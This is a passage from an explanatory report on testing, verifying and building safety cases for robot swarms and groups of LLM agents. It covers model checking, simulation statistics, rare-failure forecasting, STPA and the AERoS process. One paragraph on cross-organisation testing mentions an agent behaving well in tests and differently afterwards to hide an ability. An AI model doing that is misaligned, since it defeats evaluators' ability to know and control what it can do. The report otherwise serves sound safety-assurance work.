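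A proof, like a contract between components, covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down. For example, a model checker using Winfield and colleagues' second property would have passed a swarm that had split.

### How far this is from LLM agents

No foreseeable increase in computing power would let these methods handle a large language model (LLM) directly. The alpha robot had 200 states. If an LLM agent's state is the text in its context window, an agent with a 100-token text and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible states, and real agents read far longer texts. The network in the guarding game had one input and two hidden layers of four neurons each, while an LLM has billions of parameters.

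Recent theoretical work continues to widen the class of systems that researchers can check, though it does not yet include language models. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) deals with several interacting neural agents that have memory, unlike those in many earlier methods. It shows that checking their behaviour over unlimited time is undecidable in general, but offers procedures that can settle some cases by examining finite paths. *Atomic Gliders and CA as Language Generators (Extended Version)* (2025) studies identical agents in a line or ring that all update at once according to their neighbours' states, like the cells of a cellular automaton. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) covers networks of any size whose members share counters.

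A more promising approach is to leave the language model out of the proof. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify, a system that applies model checking to the program that coordinates LLM agents, while assuming that the language model may return any answer. Suppose the hospital's program passes text to its public website only after a person has approved it. A model checker could prove that nothing reaches the website without approval, and the proof would remain valid if the hospital switched language models or an attacker manipulated the current one.

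Such an agent is again a small template with a few free choices, so the methods for any number of agents could in principle apply to it. But the proof can establish only what holds whatever the models write. For example, it could not show that a group of agents will agree on a letter, because agents that may name any letter at any time might never agree. Most of the group behaviour that researchers have observed in LLM agents depends on the models' tendencies, which this approach deliberately ignores. One could add these tendencies as probabilities, as Lomuscio and Pirovano did for the ants, but somebody would have to measure them, and they change with each agent's history.

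Researchers have so far applied little of the older work on multi-agent systems to LLM agents. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), no known study uses that work to verify that LLM agents follow a negotiation protocol. The paper instead checks individual messages as the agents send them. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no method that was sound, complete and scalable and also preserved the intended meaning of the requirements and the agents' usefulness. They rated AgentVerify as being at high risk of bias, along with other studies in a group that had problems such as thin evaluation and unquantified claims.

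Dantas and colleagues consider specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the time. A proof based on a wrong translation could be flawless and still concern the wrong requirement. AI systems that write long computer-checked proofs may soon prove properties of particular swarms that no general procedure can handle, but people will still have to make sure that those are the properties they need.

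## What can simulation and testing show about behaviour at scale?

When engineers cannot prove how a system will behave, they can still run it and observe what it does. A test can include much of what proofs about swarms leave out, such as the space that robots take up and how a particular language model tends to respond. But testing shows only what happens in the runs engineers carry out, and they may run a system with ten thousand components very few times.

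### Assembling the whole system

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes simulation, in which real agents act in a virtual world, as the main method of testing before deployment. The simulation should include every agent with its actual model, instructions and tools, the channels the agents communicate through, and the controls meant to restrain them. Rewording an agent's prompt or giving it an extra tool effectively makes it a different agent, so the guide suggests rewording the prompts without changing their meaning to test whether the group's behaviour depends on such details.

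The simulation also has to run long enough, because an agent's decisions depend on the messages it has already received. After several rounds of interaction, an agent may behave quite differently than it did at the start.

### Varying the size and the connections

A size sweep repeats the same test with different numbers of components and compares a macro variable across the sizes. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, ran a large sweep using the game in which randomly paired agents try to name the same word. Because thousands of language-model agents would have cost too much to run, they simulated agents that chose between two words with probabilities measured from a real model for every possible memory. The simulations closely matched runs with the real models, so individual responses and random pairing seem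 enough to explain the biases of these groups.

Larger groups settled on the favoured word more often. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and 100 per cent over four increasing group sizes. In small groups, a word that gets ahead by luck quickly takes over, but in large groups luck averages out and the agents' shared tendencies determine the result.

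The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents (Llama, with the words "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen, with the words "Black" and "White"). Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so extrapolating from a test with two agents would have given the wrong direction. For two other pairs of words, Llama groups reached agreement less often beyond a certain size. A result that is stable over several sizes can therefore change at a larger one, and testing a range of sizes can suggest an emergence threshold but cannot prove one.

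A simple model can show engineers which sizes to test most thoroughly. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), De Marzo, Castellano and García found that an agent shown its peers' opinions on a question with two answers adopts the first answer with probability

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the share of peers who favour the first answer minus the share who favour the second, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If every agent behaves this way, the next value of m is on average 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm). When β is 1 or less, only m = 0, an even split, stays the same on average. When β is 1.5, m = 0.86 also stays the same on average, with 93 per cent of agents on one side. A small change in β near 1 can therefore determine whether a large group agrees at all.

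*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the limit on the size of group that can reach consensus to how each agent perceives its peers' opinions. If agents responded only to the percentage of peers holding each opinion, β would be the same for ten peers as for a thousand, and there would be no maximum group size for consensus. A limit exists only if β falls below 1 as the list of opinions gets longer. An engineer could measure how β changes by showing a single agent invented lists of different lengths, and then concentrate the group runs, which need more computation, around the predicted limit.

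In that model every agent sees all the others, so the size of the group and the number of contacts increase together. A good sweep varies them separately. In the error cascade, the threshold of 27 agents is a threshold of 26 contacts per agent, so a thousand agents with nine contacts each would pass the test, while fifty fully connected agents would fail it. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that older models of contagion assumed whether people respond to the number or the fraction of their contacts who have adopted something, but that researchers can measure this for LLM agents. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), each message counts for less as an agent's inbox grows, so the number of agents that must start with the right answer for the group to reach it depends on how many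 sources each agent reads.

Averages can hide a sharp change. If we plant one error in the group of fifty, it reaches about forty agents in four runs out of five and dies out almost at once in the other. The average is about 32 agents, but hardly any of the runs come close to that number, so engineers also need to look at individual runs.

### What a clean run is worth

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of its runs. The probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this probability is still at least 5 per cent is

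p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failures per run |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The agents in a run are not independent, so five runs without a failure count as five observations, even with 10,000 agents in each. The upper bound on the failure rate per run is 45 per cent, the same as for five runs with ten agents each. Treating the 50,000 agents as independent observations would give a misleading bound of 0.006 per cent.

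Even a bound of 1 per cent may be too weak for a system in regular use. If a cloakroom jams on 1 per cent of evenings and runs every night, it has a 97 per cent chance of jamming at least once in a year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance of a jam is below 10 per cent, engineers would need about 10,400 evenings without a jam. They could not run that many with real robots before deployment, but they could in a fast simulator.

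Planting a fault can make each run much more informative. If one error in the group of fifty spreads four times in five, the chance that it dies out in every one of five runs is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. Five runs with a planted error would almost certainly expose the problem, whereas five ordinary runs might not contain an error. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend interventions of this kind, such as adding a malfunctioning agent or cutting a communication channel, over many repetitions under normal conditions. The engineer still has to guess which fault matters, and has to multiply the failure rate in these runs by how often such errors occur to get the overall rate.

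### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking samples the paths through a model instead of exploring all of them. *Dependability Analysis of Control Systems using SystemC and Statistical Model Checking* (2015) describes how a program simulates many independent runs and counts how many satisfy a property written in temporal logic. The property must have a time limit, so that a finite run can show whether it holds. "Always eventually connected" would therefore have to be replaced with a property such as "reconnected within 30 seconds of every separation during the first hour".

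The method can answer two questions. One is whether the property holds with at least some required probability. For this the program can simulate runs one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. The other is what the probability is. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives the number of runs needed to estimate it to within an error of δ, with confidence 1 − α:

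n = (1/2δ²) ln(2/α), rounded up.

For an error of one percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, the number of simulation runs, n, is 18,445. It is the same for five robots as for five thousand, so there is no state explosion, although each run takes longer with more robots.

Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems*, combined this method with simulations of individual robots to estimate how likely a swarm is to show a given emergent behaviour. It suits requirements that the proofs covering any number of robots could not express. One example is the cloakroom's limit on the share of robots standing still, which a program can check by counting them at every moment of a run. The result is approximate, and it applies to one size of swarm in the simulator rather than to real robots.

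An error of one percentage point is also too large for measuring a failure rate of one in 10,000 runs. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million, and the error is still ten times the failure rate.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling gets round this by changing the system so that it fails more often and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to harmful answers. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by

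(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model gives a harmful answer. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95 per cent of the time. If one in ten of the unsafe version's answers is harmful, 500 samples from it contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of around 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. The researchers estimated probabilities of this size from 500 samples.

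Another technique, multilevel splitting, builds up to a failure in stages. For the cloakroom, engineers could simulate a thousand evenings and save the state of each simulation in which five robots got stuck at the doorway. They would continue each saved state many times with fresh random choices, save those in which ten robots got stuck, and so on. If there are four stages and one run in ten passes each stage, the probability of a full jam is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and engineers can estimate it from a few thousand partial runs. This works when failures build up gradually in some quantity engineers can measure, but it would not help much with a failure that happens in a single step.

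Both techniques produce many failures on purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe, which is one reason to look for a method that does not need failures.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed such a method for single models. A model that answers a thousand test questions safely may still fail when it answers a billion. But each question has some probability of causing a failure, and researchers can measure that probability even if it is tiny. For example, they can calculate how likely a model is to produce a particular harmful sentence without seeing it do so.

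Jones and colleagues convert each question's probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which increases with p. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above ψ is close to a straight line for high scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that one question in n should exceed, where n is the number of questions the model will face in use. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p for the worst question by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴·⁵. The exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase, so we would expect about 10⁻³·⁴ for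 the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻²·⁵, or 1 in 340, for the worst of 100,000.

In the main tests, older Claude models were asked for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 questions were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

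The average error over all combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If 72 per cent of the errors were at most tenfold, which is already a wide margin, the rest must have averaged at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors probably concerned very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02, but such probabilities matter over many questions. If a million questions each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one harmful answer.

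The experiments used up to about 1,000 times as many questions as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of questions, but they could not check this. Their test questions also always came from the same source as the deployment questions. Schwarzer and Niekum show that forecasts can fail when a test misses a rare, unusually dangerous kind of question. If one question in 10,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million contains about a hundred. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary questions. On real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models that Schwarzer and Niekum tried. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

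They conclude that no forecaster can predict a model's responses to rare questions from its responses to common ones if the two are largely unrelated. Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast is accurate, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two small test settings. The training set must be large enough to include the rare kinds of question, so the remedy moves part of the problem to an earlier stage.

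The method might also work for a swarm. Schwarzer and Niekum have already applied it beyond questions and answers, to an agent that crosses a grid with hidden traps. Engineers could score each simulated evening by the largest share of robots that stood still at once, then extend the line from a thousand evenings to a hundred thousand. This would forecast behaviour over more evenings with the same number of robots, but not with more robots, because the tail of the distribution may have a different shape in a larger swarm.

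### Five robots in a cloakroom

Errors in the simulator can affect the results of all these methods. One check is to study the same system in several ways and compare the results. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) developed this approach for people working with robots. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues applied it to the cloakroom swarm, with five robots collecting three carriers in a room 3.7 metres square. Robots were not allowed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time could enter the amber zone around it.

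They ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds each in a simple simulator and 10 in a detailed one, which included friction and collisions and ran the same code as the real robots. They used the data from both to build a formal model, then checked it for about 55 properties with a model checker. Finally, they ran five trials with real robots, which they tracked with cameras.

The robots broke the fire-exit rule in both simulators and in the real room. The times differed a good deal:

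| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

Chance may explain some of the gap, since there were only 10 simulated trials and five real ones. The cameras also sometimes lost sight of a robot, once for almost 23 seconds. Still, the simulation was too optimistic on all three measures. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to estimate the real one. Here the factor would have been 1.6, 4.0 or 2.6, depending on the measure, so a factor that fits one hazard may be too small for another in the same room. If the simulation produced no failures, engineers would have to apply the factor to the upper bound on the failure rate, because any multiple of zero is zero.

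Agreement between methods is most convincing when an error in one would not affect the others. The formal model was built from the simulators' data, so a simulator error would have carried over into the model, and only the real robots were a fully independent check. Showing that the swarm was unsafe also took less evidence than showing it was safe would have. A single robot in the red zone breaks the rule, but after five trials with real robots and no violations, a failure rate as high as 45 per cent would still have been possible.

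The number of robots limits the conclusions too. In the simple simulator, the swarm also broke the rule that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area. In a swarm of five, a single stationary robot is 20 per cent and breaks the rule, while a swarm of fifty could have four. The small test is stricter in that respect, but five robots can hardly form the kind of crowd that the rule is meant to prevent.

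### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each of which exposes the world to a little more risk than the one before:

1. Simulations and probing, with simplified problems that give early clues about how the agents interact.
2. Sandboxed testing, with realistic conditions but no connection to the outside world.
3. Pilot programmes, with real work on a small scale and extra human supervision.
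4. Full deployment, with monitoring for both known and unknown failures.

If the results of one stage conflict with the previous stage's, the developers should find out why before continuing. The stages cannot remove every difference between the test and the real system. In a pilot, for instance, the extra supervisors may correct the agents' misunderstandings so often that nobody notices how badly the agents coordinate by themselves. A pilot is also small, so it may stay below a threshold that the full system will cross.

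They also ask developers to consider whether a test is valid, meaning that it justifies the conclusion people draw from it. A coordination benchmark might count the messages in which agents agree, but agents can agree and still do the wrong thing. A selfish move in a stylised game may not predict selfishness in a real negotiation. For our cloakroom, time spent in the red zone is a reasonable measure of a blocked exit, but a blocked exit matters far more during a fire, and none of the trials included a fire.

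### When the evaluation fails

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same institute, describes how evaluation itself can fail. The most basic failure is to test only the individual agents. Testing the whole system avoids this but requires repeated runs of every configuration, so most existing methods use simplified simulations. This leaves what Reid and colleagues call a wide validity gap between the test and the deployment.

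Long runs produce more text than people can read, so developers often use another language model as a judge. If the judge detects only a fraction s of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate must be divided by s. After 300 apparently clean runs, a judge that misses half of all failures leaves a bound of 2 per cent instead of 1. This calculation assumes that the judge misses failures at random. A judge built on the same model as the agents may overlook the same errors they do and miss the same failure every time, in which case further runs do not help. The 2025 guide recommends checking a judge against human readers, and repeating the check whenever the agents, their tasks or their connections change.

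Testing is also harder when agents belong to several organisations, because no company can put its competitors' agents into its own sandbox. The companies could agree to test their agents together in a shared environment. Otherwise, each has to simulate the others' agents, perhaps with copies of its own, and the result depends on how well it guesses their behaviour. Another organisation's agent may also behave well in a test and differently afterwards if its owner has a reason to hide what it can do. No number of tests can rule out a concealed ability, although a single example is enough to show that an agent has one.

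### Agents that change after the test

The bound from n clean runs applies only to the system tested. If a company replaces the model behind its agents, then strictly speaking the count of clean runs restarts at zero. Earlier results may still be relevant, but someone has to argue that the change does not affect them.

Agents that learn from each other change even when their developers do not update them. Three hundred one-week simulations without a failure provide no direct evidence about how the agents will behave in their third month, when they may have worked out new strategies or settled into new conventions. Developers can run longer tests, or they can clear the agents' memories every week to return the agents to the condition in which they were tested. Clearing the memories also discards anything useful the agents have learned, and it does not reset their surroundings.

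Deployment changes those surroundings too. Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers are competing for the same scarce slots, and the test no longer resembles the market. They recommend updating the test environment regularly. They also recommend comparing an agent's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour, so that developers can tell whether the agent itself has changed even while the market changes.

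### Failures nobody looked for

A simulation run counts as clean when it passes the checks someone wrote. Ten thousand simulated evenings without a blocked exit may include many on which guests waited an hour for their coats, but nobody will notice unless the wait was measured. More runs do not help, and neither do rare-event methods, which need a definition of failure before they can make failures more frequent in the simulation.

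Detailed records of simulation trials can reveal problems that no requirement covers. Abeywickrama and colleagues noticed that their simulated robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than searching for carriers, picking them up or dropping them off, which could lead to livelock. They found this because they had recorded what every robot was doing throughout each trial, not just whether the swarm had broken a rule. Engineers can also search such records for newly identified hazards without repeating the trials, as long as the records include the quantities that the new check needs.

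## How is a safety argument for a whole system built?

Proofs, simulations and trials provide evidence, but people still need a safety case, which is an argument from that evidence that the system is safe enough to use. A safety case can address only the hazards its writers have identified, so they begin by looking for hazards.

### Safety as a property of the whole

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as an emergent property. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, contrast it with weight. Engineers can weigh the parts of an aircraft one at a time and add up the results. They can analyse safety this way only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole aircraft, operates independently of the others and has no feedback loop with them. Systems that rely heavily on software rarely meet these conditions.

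As a result, an accident can happen even though no component has failed. On the Mars Polar Lander, the software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up. In another case, Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off them. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as cars on a ferry do.

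Leveson concludes that engineers should treat safety as a problem of control. If every airline could schedule its flights as it liked, too many aircraft might try to land in Chicago at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control prevents this by imposing limits on every airline, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. On this view, accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces such a limit, and a broken component is only one possible reason for that failure.

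### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson's method for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. We can try them on the cloakroom swarm.

The analysis starts with losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable, such as an injured guest or a lost jacket. Analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. For example, robots blocking the exits will lead to injuries if there is a fire. A hazard's description must not mention a component or a cause, because a hazard called "wheel motor fails" would draw attention away from jams in which every motor works. Reversing the blocked-exit hazard gives a safety constraint, which is that the robots must keep the exits clear.

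The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and programs control what. Each controller sends commands, called control actions, to the level below and receives feedback from it. Each controller also has a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. In the cloakroom, a manager decides how many robots to use, trained supervisors can stop or redirect them, and each robot's program drives its own wheels. The diagram alone can reveal a flaw. If robots can exchange data only within five metres, a robot on the far side of a large room gets no feedback about whether the exit is blocked.

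In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which each control action could cause a hazard:

| How the action is unsafe | Example from the cloakroom |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A supervisor does not redirect the robots when a queue forms at the exit |
| The controller gives it | A supervisor stops all the robots while some of them are standing in the exit |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A robot slows down only after it has come close to a guest |
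| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A robot keeps waiting for others that are waiting for it |

The context is essential because designers would not include an action that was always unsafe. During a fire, for example, an emergency stop meant to protect people could leave robots blocking their way out. The analysis should also include the manager's choice of how many robots to use, since fifty may be safe and five hundred unsafe. STPA can therefore take account of the number of robots, but it does not calculate the number at which the system becomes unsafe.

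The last step is to write scenarios that explain why an unsafe action might occur. The controller may have failed, followed a flawed rule, received an unsafe command from another controller or had a wrong process model. In Thomas's (2024) account of the lander crash, vibration in the legs produced false feedback, the process model wrongly showed the lander on the ground, and the computer disabled the thrusters in the air. In the cloakroom, a supervisor might stop the robots because the written fire procedure requires it. Analysts also consider safe commands that fail in transmission, such as a "clear the exit" command that does not reach robots out of radio range. One remedy for both scenarios would be to program every robot to respond to a fire alarm by leaving the exit area on its own before it stops.

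### Counting the hazards

Older methods concentrate on failures. Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction. Analysts list the ways each component can fail, trace the effects on the system, and rate each failure by its severity, probability and ease of detection. An FMEA of a cloakroom robot would include a broken wheel, but could easily miss a jam among robots that are all working properly.

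Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. A trial at Japan's space agency fits the first part of this claim. According to a presentation by HyungJun Kim, STPA found everything in an existing fault tree, along with further scenarios involving design flaws and software errors.

Other studies support the claim less well. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but only 13 were the same, so FMEA missed nine that STPA found and STPA missed eight that FMEA found. The study applied each method only once, and part of the difference may come from the analysts.

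In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly assigned 21 students to three groups, which used fault trees, FMEA or STPA on train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They counted safety requirements rather than hazards. The STPA group identified more requirements but took longer, which contradicts the claim that STPA takes less time, at least for beginners. The evidence better supports using STPA alongside older methods than replacing them.

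STPA is also limited for swarms because, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge, a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close components are to one another. Jams depend on how close the robots are, so analysts of a robot swarm need a floor plan as well as a control diagram.

### The six stages of AERoS

Once engineers have a list of hazards, they need a process for turning it into requirements, evidence and an argument. Abeywickrama and Wilson proposed one such process, AERoS, for robot swarms. It has six stages, and engineers can return to an earlier stage when they discover a problem.

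| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Hazards, the room, the robots, the intended group behaviour | Safety requirements for the swarm |
| 2. Requirements | Outputs of stage 1 | Measurable limits, checked by review and simulation |
| 3. Data | Limits from stage 2 | Test environments, measures of success, limits on what each robot can know |
| 4. Behaviour | Limits from stage 2, test environments and data limits from stage 3 | Rules for the individual robots, a record of design choices, test results |
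| 5. Verification | Limits, test scenarios, the robots' rules | A log of which requirements the swarm meets |
| 6. Deployment | The verified rules, descriptions of the room and the robots | Results from realistic trials, a list of expected differences from the tests |

At the end of each stage, engineers fill in an argument pattern, a template that links a claim to the evidence for it. The six patterns cover scope, requirements, data, behaviour, verification and deployment. Engineers draw them in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format that breaks a claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each one. The six completed arguments make up the safety case.

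For example, a verification argument might claim that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots ever stand still outside the delivery area. It would state the conditions, such as five robots in a small room, and cite the results of model checking and trials. Abeywickrama and colleagues based the requirements for their five-robot study on AERoS, and their simulated swarm failed to meet the 10 per cent requirement. Engineers could not complete the argument with that evidence and would have to revisit the robots' rules.

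The verification method depends on the requirement. Abeywickrama and Wilson recommend physical or simulated tests for faulty motors, because the physics of a bad wheel is hard to describe formally. They recommend probabilistic model checking for the time robots spend standing still.

### The cloakroom requirements

Stage 2 produces four types of requirement. The cloakroom examples include:

| Type | Examples |
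|---|---|
| Performance | No collisions above 0.5 metres per second in a day without faults, and at most one in a day with faults |
| Adaptability | The number of stationary robots rises by less than 10 per cent if half the wheel motors fail in half of the robots |
| Human safety | Robots come within two metres of a person fewer than 10 times in 1,000 seconds, or 20 times with faults |
| Environment | The swarm works on dry, smooth floors with a slope of up to 20 degrees, and only where people carry devices that tell the robots where they are |

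The limits for faulty robots are useful because a large swarm will nearly always contain a few faulty ones. In a swarm of 500 robots that each have a 1 per cent chance of a fault on a given evening, about five will be faulty, and there is a less than 1 per cent chance that none will be.

A safety engineering expert reviewed the requirements, and the researchers tested all of them except the rule about location devices in a simulated copy of a laboratory four metres square. These checks could not show whether the requirements make sense for a large event. Suppose that every handover of a jacket brings a robot within two metres of a guest. With at most nine such encounters in 1,000 seconds, returning 50 jackets takes about an hour and a half, but returning 10,000 takes almost 13 days. At a large event, the swarm could not obey this limit and return the jackets in a reasonable time unless it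 left them somewhere for guests to collect.

Another requirement allows at most four robots at a time to ask a trained person for help. If a hundred robots got stuck in a jam, 96 of them could not ask. One person may monitor at most 20 robots, so a swarm of 500 would need at least 25 supervisors, who together could receive only four requests at once.

The requirements for test data have a similar gap. The examples require repeated simulations with different environments and faults, but an engineer could satisfy them all without varying the number of robots.

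### What AERoS adds to machine-learning guidance

AERoS adapts AMLAS, a process for assuring the safety of machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines safety-case patterns with a method for producing the evidence during development. AMLAS covers a single learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), for instance, applies it to the pedestrian detector in a car's emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 items of evidence.

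AERoS keeps the six stages and argument patterns of AMLAS but applies them to the behaviour of a robot swarm. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the performance and robustness of the learned model. AERoS adds requirements about how the swarm copes with change, how it behaves around people and where it can operate. It also replaces model training with the design of rules for individual robots. Engineers may write these rules by hand, copy them from nature or produce them by simulated evolution. Because each robot has only local information, the data stage also limits what each one may store, sense and receive.

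Abeywickrama and Wilson acknowledge that they have not worked through a complete example, so readers cannot yet judge from their paper how convincing the finished safety case would be. They also left out robots that learn, and suggest applying AMLAS to these. But AMLAS is for components whose training ends before use. Neither their process nor AMLAS provides all that would be needed for a swarm whose robots keep learning from one another.

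### Criticisms of safety cases

The people who write a safety case usually want permission to use the system, and their task is to show that it is safe. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and explain away evidence against it. A team might dismiss a jam in one simulated evening as a fault in the simulator, but never question the simulator after a run without jams.

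One remedy is to have people who gain nothing from approval try to refute the argument. Hazard analysis can also help, because analysts look for ways the system could cause harm. In STPA, a hazard analysis method, they must record an unsafe action even if the design already includes a safeguard against it, so they cannot drop an awkward hazard by assuming the safeguard will work.

A large amount of evidence can also give false confidence. Suppose two methods each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1 per cent, but if both depend on the same faulty simulator, it could be as high as 10 per cent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, therefore asks the writers of safety cases to say which assumptions their pieces of evidence share.

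Unknown hazards are a more basic problem, because a safety case can be sound for every hazard it lists and still omit a serious one. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that a safety case cannot provide high assurance unless its writers searched for hazards systematically. It cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents.

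A systematic search can still miss hazards, but comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how many. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish appear in a second catch. If we treat the hazards in Sulaman and colleagues' study in the same way, the estimated total is

21 × 22 / 13 ≈ 36.

The two methods found 30 hazards between them, so about six would remain undiscovered. This assumes that a hazard found by one method is no more likely to be found by the other. Some hazards are probably easy to find with either method, so the number still undiscovered is likely to be higher. The estimate also depends on how finely the analysts divide hazards up, but it is better than assuming that the list is complete.

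A safety case can also become outdated as the system changes. The cloakroom's operator might add robots, update their software or move to a venue with narrower doors without revising the approved document. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that every case state which changes or observations would require a new assessment or restrictions on use. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites work on dynamic assurance cases, which track each claim as the system changes. Under its own method, which covers evidence about a single AI system, evidence from one deployment does not automatically count for another.

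These replies work only if somebody monitors the system after deployment and notices the change. They also take more work for a group than for a single component. Replacing one robot's software may invalidate only the evidence about that robot if the property is compositional, but otherwise it can invalidate every test of the whole swarm.

### Safety cases for groups of AI agents

A complete safety case for a population of AI agents is hard to find in work published in 2025 and 2026. Several publications from those years cover groups of agents, but they offer guidance, frameworks or proposals rather than an argument that a particular system is acceptably safe.

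*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations to test agents together even when each has been judged safe alone. It also recommends testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, because such deployments could fail together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers the possibility that a group of agents could suddenly reach artificial general intelligence. It proposes four layers of defence: markets designed to reward good behaviour, basic safety for each agent, monitoring and regulation. A safety case based on this proposal would have to apply it to a particular group of agents, provide evidence that each layer works, and show that a single weakness could not defeat several layers at once.

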